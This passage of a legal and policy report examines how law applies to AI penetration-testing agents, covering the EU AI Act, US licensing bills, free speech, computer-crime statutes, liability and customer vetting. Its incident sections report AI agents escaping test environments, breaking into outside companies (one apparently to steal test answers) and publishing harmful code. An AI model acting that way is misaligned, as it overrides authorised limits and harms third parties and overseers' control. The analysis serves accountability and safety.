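The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main duties relevant to agents like Gannet on the developer of the underlying model. Developers of general-purpose models must document them. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The European code of practice for these developers, published in 2025, lists offensive cyber abilities among the risks to assess. Companies do not need a licence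 to release a model, but the European Commission can order them to restrict or withdraw one.

The Act exempts models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also generally exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. A university that uses an agent to attack a practice network in its own laboratory would normally be outside the Act. If the university then posted the agent for anyone to use, it would have a harder time showing that research was the sole purpose.

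The university could probably also rely on the exemption for free and open-source systems. It excludes prohibited and high-risk systems and those with special transparency duties, but a testing agent does not obviously belong in any of these groups. Open-weight models are also exempt from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. The Act therefore applies to the most powerful open-weight models but largely not to the scaffold that turns one into a testing agent.

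Harrow could take on a model developer's duties if it retrained an existing model heavily enough. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Training a large model further on records of past tests would normally use far less.

Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to deal with the trade in commercial hacking tools and services, including spyware. In April 2025, participating governments backed a voluntary code of practice for states, organised around accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. The code allows for lawful uses of these tools and encourages governments to regulate their own purchases and use of them, as well as their exporters.

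Governments could apply the code to packaged and hosted agents. For example, a ministry that buys penetration tests could require its suppliers to log every command and stay within the agreed scope. The code would have much less effect on a free scaffold, which anyone can download without becoming a customer. It is also not legally binding on the states that support it.

### Licensing proposals in the United States

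American policy moved towards licensing during 2026, even though the government said it was avoiding licensing. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the 2 June executive order setting up the voluntary review process explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing before release. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic its licensing letter ten days later.

By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) was describing the arrangement as licensing in practice. The administration had not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered, and developers who wanted to publish weights could not plan around it.

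#### Should open-weight models face the same review?

The voluntary process apparently leaves out open-weight models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) considers this a mistake. He cites Meta, whose closed Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside company's systems during a security test after a testing contractor's error gave it internet access. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test that version less just because people will be able to download it.

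Opponents argue that testing an open model is pointless because users can strip out its safeguards, sometimes in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat a closed model's safeguards, for example through further training. That reply is only partly convincing, because a closed model's developer can notice the attempt and cut the user off. A better answer would be to test open-weight models with their safeguards removed, since that is how an attacker would use them. Reviewers would then learn what the release would add to an attacker's abilities.

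MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail. He accepts that copies would survive abroad but argues that a ban could still reach the websites that host weights and the cloud companies that run them. This would probably deter ordinary businesses and casual criminals. But a capable group that had already saved a copy could run it on its own machines, and MacCarthy himself says that dealing with foreign facilities requires cooperation with China.

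#### The bills in Congress

In July 2026, a bipartisan bill in Congress would have let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, give AI companies a legal duty of care, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

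Three more detailed proposals followed. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act announced an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the Act's later discussion draft with two other bills. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, allow the government to block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

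| Bill | Who would test models | How release would work |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government could block a dangerous model, but would set no binding safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block them |

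All three bills focus on advanced models, so Harrow would probably not need approval to publish Gannet's scaffold, although the developer of the model inside it might need it for the model. Regulating the model is reasonable, because most of a simple agent's ability comes from it. But approval would have to come before the weights are public, because an emergency shutdown order would work on a hosted model and do almost nothing about downloaded copies.

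The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against outsiders. This liability seems to fit an agent that goes beyond its scope during an authorised test better than one that a criminal deliberately aims at a victim.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three but worry about its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated in February, it would grow about fourteenfold in those 18 months.

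### How free speech limits a licensing law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to require permission before publication. Courts call such a requirement a prior restraint and review it more strictly than punishment after publication. The amendment does not bind private bodies, so it does not stop a conference from rejecting a paper or a website from removing an agent.

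The best-known cases concern export controls on encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. The State Department refused permission for both. Bernstein sued, and Rozenshtein (2024) recounts the case in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*.

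A federal court ruled for Bernstein, and a Ninth Circuit appeals panel agreed in 1999. The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, not what it expressed, but the panel held that a program's usefulness does not remove its protection. The ruling covered source code but not object code.

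Lawyers still cite the opinion, although it has no legal force. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, and the dispute ended before they ruled.

The ruling in *Junger v. Daley* still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In 2000, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it also said that judges should consider what the code can do when they decide whether the government may regulate it. A year later, the Second Circuit accepted that source code was speech but still upheld an order against distributing software for decoding DVDs.

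#### Scaffolds and weights

These cases give a published scaffold a fairly good claim to protection. Cochise consists of short Python code and English prompts, published partly to show other researchers how such an agent works. A law requiring Harrow to get a licence before posting something similar would face a serious challenge. The government would have a better chance of defending a narrow rule about code that disguises payloads, because it could justify the rule by what that code does.

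Model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection. Rozenshtein argues on the legal website Lawfare that even an expert cannot read ideas from billions of numbers, and that weights mainly instruct a machine. He allows for exceptions, such as distributing weights to protest against regulation. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) also think that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Another Lawfare article takes the opposing view that language models are pure speech. The Supreme Court has not settled the matter.

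Rozenshtein's argument seems better for a model that people download to run. If courts accept it, the Constitution will protect the scaffold, which adds relatively little ability, more strongly than the weights, which add most of it. Congress would then be reasonably free to regulate the weights, which are the more dangerous part.

Congress would still have to write the law carefully. Mark and Scher warn that agencies probably need new legislation before they can license models, because the Supreme Court expects clear authority from Congress for decisions of major importance. They distinguish licensing a model from classifying AI research as secret, which would require the government to meet the very demanding standard of showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Thorlin (2026) likewise concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent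 rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections without waiting for the courts to decide. This is sensible, because a law without these protections could be struck down if a court later decided that weights are speech.

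The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court said such a board must decide quickly and, if it wants to ban a film, must promptly go to court and prove its case. The Ninth Circuit panel relied on similar principles in Bernstein's case, where officials had broad discretion and the applicant had no assurance of a prompt court decision.

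Suppose a law gave officials 30 days to review a tuned model that Harrow wanted to publish. Under the *Freedman* approach, Harrow could publish on day 31 unless the government had gone to court. There, officials would have to explain what the model added beyond those attackers could already download.

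## When is a test run by an agent lawful?

In most countries a test is lawful if the people entitled to control the systems have agreed to it, whether a person or an agent runs it. This rule is harder to apply when an agent goes beyond the systems the client has authorised it to test, because computer-crime laws generally require that a person intended to gain access.

The law deals separately with access to the target, making or supplying the tool, and research done without prior permission. A consultant can lawfully own Gannet and still commit a crime by using it. A researcher without prior permission may be safe from prosecution in Belgium but not in Britain.

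### Permission to enter

The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, prohibits obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. The Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of exceeding authorised access in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the case of a police sergeant who looked up a number plate in an official database for money. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), people exceed their access by taking information from areas that are off limits to them, such as restricted files, but not by looking at permitted information for an improper purpose.

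The boundary of a test therefore matters more than the tester's motives. If the consultant may test a server but not the payroll database on it, Gannet exceeds its authorised access by opening the database. If Gannet stays in the permitted areas but runs at noon instead of at night, the consultant has broken her contract but probably not this part of the CFAA. The Court did not decide whether a contract alone can put an area off limits. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that the Justice Department stresses technical barriers as well as contractual ones.

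An owner can also withdraw permission. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a 2016 case in which a federal appeals court held that a company broke the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook after a cease-and-desist letter, even though users had willingly shared their passwords.

Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* depends more on what the person knew. To be guilty under section 1, a person must intend to access a program or data and know that the access is unauthorised. They need not have a particular computer in mind, so someone who tells an agent to break into whatever it can find is still guilty.

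Section 202a of the German Criminal Code covers gaining unauthorised access to specially protected data by overcoming the protection. German courts generally treat people as acting intentionally if they foresee a result as possible and accept it. This could matter for an operator who knows that her agent sometimes goes outside the authorised scope and runs it anyway.

### Laws against the tool

About 80 states have joined the Budapest Convention, the 2001 treaty on cybercrime. Article 6 requires them to outlaw making, selling or distributing programs designed or adapted primarily for computer crime, if the person doing so intends them to be used for such crime. It expressly excludes tools for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system, and it lets states opt out of most of its requirements.

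The British version, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, is stricter. It carries up to two years in prison for making or supplying a program intending someone to misuse it. Supplying a program is also an offence if the supplier believes misuse is likely.

That wording creates a problem for a published agent. If Harrow posts Gannet's code and thousands of people download it, at least one of them will probably be a criminal. If that were enough, nearly every public security tool would be illegal. Under their guidance, British prosecutors avoid this result by considering whether the maker developed the program solely for crime, whether it is sold through legitimate channels, and how widely it is used lawfully. A new agent with few lawful users would do worse on the last factor than Metasploit.

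Section 202c of the German criminal code prohibits preparing a hacking offence by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit one. When it came into force in 2007, testers feared it would ban their tools. But in 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the section covers a program only if its maker developed or modified it with criminal intent and there is outward evidence of that intent, so a program is not covered merely because it is suitable for crime.

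The CFAA has no general offence of making hacking tools. American prosecutors can charge a supplier with conspiracy or with aiding a crime, but they must prove more than a careless sale.

Liability under all these laws depends on what the maker or supplier intended or believed, much as License Exception ACE depends on what an exporter knows about unauthorised use. The original release of a scaffold therefore does not become criminal because someone later swaps the model. Harrow's legal position would be weaker, especially in Britain, if it kept supplying Gannet after learning that most of its customers were criminals.

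### Research without permission

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge people for good-faith security research. The announcement, reposted in full in *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* (Dissent, 2022), defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm.

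The policy gives researchers only partial protection. It does not bind state prosecutors, and the Justice Department can change it without asking Congress. Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022) points out that companies can still sue researchers. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that the executive order of 2 June 2026, which set up voluntary model reviews, also directed the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order does not repeal the research policy, but it gives prosecutors a reason to look closely at anyone who runs an agent without permission.

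British campaigners have long asked for a statutory defence for researchers. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government would look at creating one. Apparently nothing had changed by July 2026, when Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) warned that organisations that break into systems for defensive reasons would have to hope that prosecutors would use their discretion not to charge them. On 19 October ministers tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill meant to help the government learn how AI incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

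In November 2024, Germany's Justice Ministry published a draft law that would have let researchers lawfully access a system to find and report a flaw, if the access was necessary for that purpose. The draft left section 202c unchanged, since someone preparing lawful research is not preparing an offence. The governing coalition collapsed the same month, and the draft never became law. The next coalition promised in 2025 to give researchers legal certainty, but they cannot rely on that promise as a defence in court.

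Belgium has protected security research done without prior permission since February 2023, and moved the rules into its cybersecurity law of April 2024. Researchers must act without intent to harm and do no more than is necessary and proportionate to confirm the flaw. They have 24 hours to send a first notice to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and 72 hours to send a full report. They may not publish without the centre's agreement.

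Portugal added a similar protection to its cybercrime law through a December 2025 decree. The protection excludes researchers who seek payment beyond their normal professional earnings and rules out methods such as phishing, installing malware and disrupting a service.

| Country | Offence of entering a system | Offence of making or supplying tools | Protection without prior permission |
|---|---|---|---|
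| United States | Intentional access without or beyond authorisation | No general offence | Federal charging policy of 2022 |
| United Kingdom | Access the person knows is unauthorised | Intending misuse, or supplying in the belief that it is likely | Proposed defence only |
| Germany | Intentionally overcoming protection to reach data | Programs whose purpose is an offence | Draft of 2024 lapsed; reform promised in 2025 |
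| Belgium | Intentional unauthorised access | Follows the Budapest Convention | Statutory, since 2023 |
| Portugal | Intentional unauthorised access | Follows the Budapest Convention | Statutory, by decree of December 2025 |

The Belgian and Portuguese conditions assume that a researcher decides each step. An agent might find dozens of possible flaws overnight, each starting its own 24-hour notice period. It might also choose a method that Portugal prohibits. An operator who wants this protection would have to block the prohibited methods in the scaffold, make the agent stop once it has confirmed a flaw, and have somebody awake to send the notices.

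### When nobody chose the target

An agent with no malicious aim may still pursue its assigned goal by methods outside its authorised scope (Alston & Bird, 2026). Several agents did this in 2026.

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known flaws, with some safeguards turned down. The models escaped through the test environment's single controlled connection to the outside and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Mishcon de Reya emphasises that nobody had told the models to attack the company. *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice* (Rutherford, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recorded about 17,000 actions and cut off the agent's access on 13 July.

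OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review records of 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found six in which a Claude model had broken into outside systems. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* describes three incidents, all in a test environment run by the security company Irregular. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online, and neither company knew this.

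- In four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library, and 15 outside systems ran it. The model had considered that this might be a real attack, then reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated.
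- An unreleased model broke into an internet application, recognised that it belonged to an unrelated party, and stopped.

In June an OpenAI agent also entered the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Nobody told the government until September, according to a November article in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

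#### Who accessed the computer?

The closest American ruling concerns a browser from the AI company Perplexity, whose assistant can buy things on Amazon for a customer who has an account there. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to stop, because Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)). The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August and sent the case back (McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges reasoned that "the CFAA contemplates access by a person" (quoted in Ballard Spahr (2026)), and that this person was the customer rather than Perplexity.

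On that reasoning, the consultant accesses the parcel company's servers when she runs Gannet, and Harrow does not access them merely by writing the scaffold. But ZwillGen cautions that the court did not decide whether a developer could ever control an agent closely enough to count as accessing a computer through it, or whether a developer might be liable under other laws.

The evaluation incidents had no outside customer to whom a court could attribute the access. OpenAI ran its own agent, so the access in its case is most obviously attributable to OpenAI. Anthropic's case is less clear because Anthropic supplied the models and Irregular supplied the environment.

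#### Did anyone intend it?

Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think prosecutors could rely on recklessness. One part of the CFAA covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. The lawyers argue that running a highly capable model with its safeguards disabled and some connection to the internet could be reckless.

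This argument has a gap, because that provision requires intentional access and applies recklessness only to the damage. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that OpenAI intentionally accessed Hugging Face by starting the test, even though OpenAI's staff had not thought of attacking that company.

Cohen and colleagues also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a student whose self-copying program spread across the early internet and did far more damage than he expected. The comparison is useful on damage but weaker on access, because Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI and Anthropic meant their agents to stay inside a test. Cohen and colleagues wrote in August that no court had yet ruled on how to judge intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

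Each incident makes it harder to claim that nobody could have expected it. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that the research paper on OpenAI's test, published two months earlier with co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, had already documented agents attacking things they were not assigned. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached its goal 210 times, but in 90 of those it used a flaw other than the assigned one. Using an unassigned flaw falls short of breaking into another company, but it was a clear warning that the model would not keep to the intended route.

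Under British law, intent would be a bigger obstacle. Mishcon de Reya doubts that section 1 of the Act fits the Hugging Face incident and asks whether Parliament should make it an offence to release a dangerous system recklessly or negligently. Section 3 already covers people who are reckless about impairing a computer, but only if they know their act is unauthorised. A new offence could fill the gap, but Parliament would have to word it carefully, since a negligence standard might also cover a careful tester whose client gave her the wrong list of addresses.

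Australian law raises the same problem. A person causes unauthorised access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, and OpenAI's probably did. But the basic offence of accessing restricted data also requires that the person intend the access and know it is unauthorised. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports calls for a prosecution. Prosecutors would need evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew while the agent was running, and the company holds most of it.

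### Can a client agree to methods nobody has chosen?

Clients of human testers have always agreed to methods they did not foresee. A client who knows that an agent will choose its own steps can agree to that on the same terms.

The client's knowledge matters, however. If the consultant describes Gannet as a scanner and Gannet then takes over a server, the client could fairly say it never agreed to a break-in. The consultant should explain that the agent may find routes she has not considered, name the effects the client will not accept, such as deleted data or a crashed shop, and say who can stop the run.

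If an agent uses an unexpected method on the agreed systems, this is mostly a contractual matter, unless it causes damage the parcel company did not authorise. Criminal law comes in when the agent reaches another business's systems, because the parcel company cannot consent on that business's behalf, however broadly it words the permission.

Cloud hosting complicates this because the parcel company controls the software on the server it rents, while the host controls the physical machine and the network around it. Large hosts such as Amazon and Microsoft publish standing rules that let customers test what they rent but forbid attacks on other customers and floods of traffic. An agent that breaks out of the rented server into the host's own systems has exceeded that permission, even if every address on the consultant's list was correct.

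### A link into a supplier's system

Suppose Gannet is testing the web shop at night and finds a saved link and password on a permitted server. They are for a route-planning service that a German supplier runs on its own machines. The agent connects through the permitted server, so the scaffold's address filter does not stop it.

| Time | What happens | Legal significance |
|---|---|---|
| 01:10 | Gannet finds the link and password | Still inside the scope |
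| 01:12 | It logs in to the supplier's system | The supplier has not agreed, but the consultant is asleep |
| 01:20 | It copies 200 records, some about other companies' customers | The supplier now has costs and perhaps a duty to report a data breach |
| 07:30 | The consultant reads the log | She knows that the access is unauthorised |
| 07:35 | She stops the run | Letting it continue would be very hard to call an accident |

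The parcel company pays for an account with the supplier, so it might argue that its tester may use the account. Whether this is right depends partly on the supplier's terms. They may allow the parcel company's contractors to view its own delivery routes, but they are very unlikely to allow anyone to view other customers' records.

If the British Act had applied, the consultant would probably have committed no offence under section 1 before 07:30, because she did not know about the access. The American position is similar but less certain, since a prosecutor could argue that she intentionally ran an agent whose job was to break into systems. In Germany, much would depend on whether she had foreseen that Gannet might enter a supplier's system and accepted that risk. It would be harder for her to deny this if Gannet had done so on two earlier jobs and she had changed nothing.

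A German case shows that a tester who deliberately gains access may be convicted even if he reports the problem. A programmer investigating a fault for a customer of a software company found a password in the company's program, used it to look into the company's database, and saw other customers' data. He reported the problem, but a court in Jülich convicted him in January 2024 under section 202a and fined him €3,000. His appeal failed. The lapsed draft might have protected him.

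The consultant's best course is to stop the agent, keep the logs, and tell both the parcel company and the supplier that morning. She should not send Gannet back in to check what it saw. The flaw may be worth reporting, but she now also has to explain the break-in.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the US government's cost-cutting office DOGE, tested Anthropic in 2026 under the company's bug-bounty programme. Its agents got into Anthropic's internal business systems in less than 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents entered through third-party software for tasks such as sales and personnel, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages.

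Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of systems. It said Cathedral had tried for days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed before turning to a supplier's. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day (Tangermann (2026), *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic also accused Cathedral of not fully following the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Washington Post's. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice.

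The version of the programme's rules that Anthropic posted in May 2026 allows researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove that it exists. Researchers may not deliberately read messages on Anthropic's systems, keep any data or compromise others' accounts. In return, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against those who follow the rules in good faith, but it reserves the sole right to decide whether they have done so.

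Under those rules, Anthropic has a decent case if the agents kept opening salary records after they had proved the flaw, and Cathedral has one if they came across the records while proving it. The public accounts do not establish which happened. A complete log would help settle this if both companies trusted it.

The rules were also not written with agents in mind. They require researchers to validate reports written by AI and forbid tools that generate heavy traffic, but they do not define what "minimally required" means for an agent that opens a hundred files in the time a person takes to read one. "Inadvertent" is also hard to apply when the operator did not choose to open anything.

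Anthropic's promise covers only its own claims. Unless the suppliers of the third-party software had also agreed to testing, they could still complain about a break-in to their systems, and a prosecutor could act without either company's approval. A test can break the rules it was run under and still be useful to its target. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the draft report and thought that Cathedral had found significant problems. Anthropic stopped using the affected software until its suppliers confirmed repairs.

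### Who pays for the damage?

Civil claims do not always require proof of intent, so a company may be liable even when a prosecutor could not convict it. A company that has suffered an intrusion can sue under the CFAA if it proves a violation and, in most cases, losses of at least $5,000 within a year, which is usually less than the cost of a few days of forensic work. It could also sue for negligence, which does not require proof that anyone meant to break in.

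The obvious defendant is the company that created the agent, according to experts cited in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, but a victim might also sue the company that deployed it. Customers might sue the company that suffered the break-in. Defendants can then seek compensation from one another, much as a shop that has compensated a customer for a faulty product can claim against the manufacturer.

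For Gannet, the operator usually seems most exposed to legal liability because she chose the client, set the limits and started the run. Happe and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about ethical responsibility. They compare the operator to someone who delegates work to another person and hold her responsible for what the agent foreseeably does. They make an exception for hidden malicious instructions in the tool or a backdoor in the model, because she could not reasonably have found them.

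Harrow would be more exposed if Gannet's address filter did not work as advertised, and the model's developer would be more exposed if it had concealed the model's tendency to ignore limits. Happe and colleagues also discuss the philosopher Luciano Floridi's theory that everyone who contributed to a harmful outcome bears full moral responsibility by default, whatever they intended. That would make the developer of a free network scanner as responsible as the person who ran the agent, and courts are unlikely to go that far.

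A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that someone else was at fault. The EU's new product-liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, but only individuals can claim under them, so the German supplier could not.

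### What contracts, logs and technical limits can settle

A contract can settle most disputes between the people who signed it. It can list the systems to be tested, name the models the consultant may use, require a new agreement before she changes one, and specify who pays if the agent goes beyond the agreed limits. But it cannot give consent on behalf of a supplier who did not sign, and a promise of compensation will not protect her from prosecution. The parcel company could reduce the problem by asking its main suppliers for permission before the test, or by excluding every outside connection from it.

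Contracts should also cover incident notification. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to require notice of incidents that begin at a vendor's supplier, with which the companies have no direct contract. According to Cohen and colleagues, two of the three organisations in Anthropic's incidents had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

Logs can show when an agent left its scope, what it copied and whether a person approved the step. They are weaker evidence of why the agent acted or why the person approved. The model's explanation may be made up, and an approval proves little if the consultant had already clicked "approve" 300 times that night. Happe and colleagues warn that people who rely heavily on a model's judgement may approve destructive actions. Logs also help only if somebody reads them. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April, but the company didn't find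 it until July.

The party that caused the damage usually has the best record of it. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision to reduce a model's safeguards, including who approved it and what containment they relied on, because a company can use a careful assessment to defend against a charge of recklessness. The same document could hurt a company that identified a risk and went ahead without addressing it.

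Of these measures, only technical limits can stop an agent before it enters the wrong system. The consultant could block all outgoing connections from the servers under test, which would have stopped Gannet at 01:12 but might also have stopped the web shop from taking orders. After its incidents, Anthropic paused external testing of unreleased models, strengthened its test infrastructure and set new requirements for outside evaluators (Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*). *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the company mainly blamed the test set-up in July, but by September accepted that the models' own behaviour was partly at fault.

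A filter that enforces a list of addresses cannot check whether the list is right. In four of Anthropic's six runs, the model attacked a real company because somebody had given a made-up target the company's name. A person could have caught the mistake beforehand by looking up the domain.

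## Can sellers and model developers vet the people who run agents?

Sellers and model developers can check who their customers are and where they work, but they can rarely check whether the owner of a particular system has agreed to a test. Vetting works better when customers use the product through an account and never receive a copy, because the company can close the account if it is misused, whereas it has no way to recall a stolen copy.

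### What happened with Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a commercial tool that testers use after a break-in to control machines and imitate a skilled attacker. Its American owner, Fortra, says the product "aspires to differ little from the advanced threat malware it emulates", so Fortra has good reason to vet its customers.

Fortra, which sells Cobalt Strike, screens every order and trial request for signs of deception and considers whether the buyer has a plausible use for the tool. It checks foreign buyers against US government lists of prohibited parties, and some customers must sign a statement of permitted uses. Fortra makes trial copies worse at evading defences. Licensed copies add a customer identifier to the files they generate, which can help investigators trace an attack to a licence. The US Commerce Department classified Cobalt Strike under 5D002, the encryption entry, and Fortra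 reports every foreign sale to the government.

Criminals obtained Cobalt Strike anyway. Recorded Future's *A Multi-Method Approach to Identifying Rogue Cobalt Strike Servers* reports that one member of the criminal forum Maza offered $25,000 for someone in the United States to buy a licensed copy and hand it over. Others stole older versions and altered them to run without a licence. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links ransomware that relied on these cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Microsoft also reports that hackers used cracked copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices in two years.

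Licence agreements don't stop criminals from using stolen copies of Cobalt Strike, so Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share information about threats, went to court. On 31 March 2023, a federal court in New York allowed them to disrupt the servers that criminals used to control those copies. Their case relied partly on copyright, since the criminals had altered the companies' code. In 2024, a British-led police operation flagged 690 internet addresses in 27 countries, and service providers had taken down 593 of them by the end of the week, according to ITPro's *Hundreds of Cobalt Strike servers have been taken offline*.

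Early in 2025, Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike in circulation had fallen by 80% in two years, though it didn't give the underlying counts. The partners had seized over 200 domains, and they took down newly detected copies in less than a week on average in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Cobalt Strike still accounted for about half of the offensive security tools detected in Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review*, which is compatible with Fortra's figure because a tool can become much rarer and remain the most common of its kind.

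Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) counts the servers that criminals use to control infected machines. Its count for Cobalt Strike fell from 3,451 in the second half of 2025 to 1,110 in the first half of 2026, while its count for Sliver, a free open-source testing framework, rose from 1,904 to 3,008, which put Sliver in first place.

Spamhaus doesn't know whether the takedowns caused the drop or attackers simply changed their methods. Its total for all kinds of malware also fell by 30%, so part of the drop may not be specific to Cobalt Strike. Even if every additional Sliver server replaced a Cobalt Strike server, that would explain less than half of the drop. The campaign therefore probably made attacks harder for some criminals, but others could switch to Sliver, which has no seller to vet them.

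Vetting alone did not keep Cobalt Strike from criminals. Pursuing the criminals' copies seems to have helped, but it took a court order, several police forces and years of work. Investigators could do this because the copies communicate with servers that can be found on the internet. A downloaded model can run on an attacker's own computer without contacting any outside server, so investigators would have much less to look for.

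### Access without a copy

Structured access means letting people use a model only through an interface that its developer controls and monitors. The developer can then vet each request as well as each customer. Irregular describes options between allowing and refusing a request, such as allowing it while monitoring the user, or only after an identity check.

Irregular suggests leaving basic techniques open to everyone, since people can easily learn them elsewhere, and requiring verification for expert techniques, whose users mostly work for known organisations. A developer might also block its model from writing exploits for a flaw published yesterday but allow them for an old flaw that most systems have already patched.

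Developers can restrict access even further. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is highest when users can steer a model directly, and much lower when they receive only a particular output, such as a patch or a security alert. Since August 2026, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5, but not to prompt the model.

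This arrangement suits code review better than penetration testing. Testers have to act on a live system and respond to what they find, so they need more direct access. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer it to people they have vetted.

### The programmes as they now stand

Anthropic first gave about 50 partners access through Project Glasswing. By 22 May 2026, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) then announced about 150 more members, each of which had to meet security requirements. Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so it is hard for outsiders to judge how fairly it chose them.

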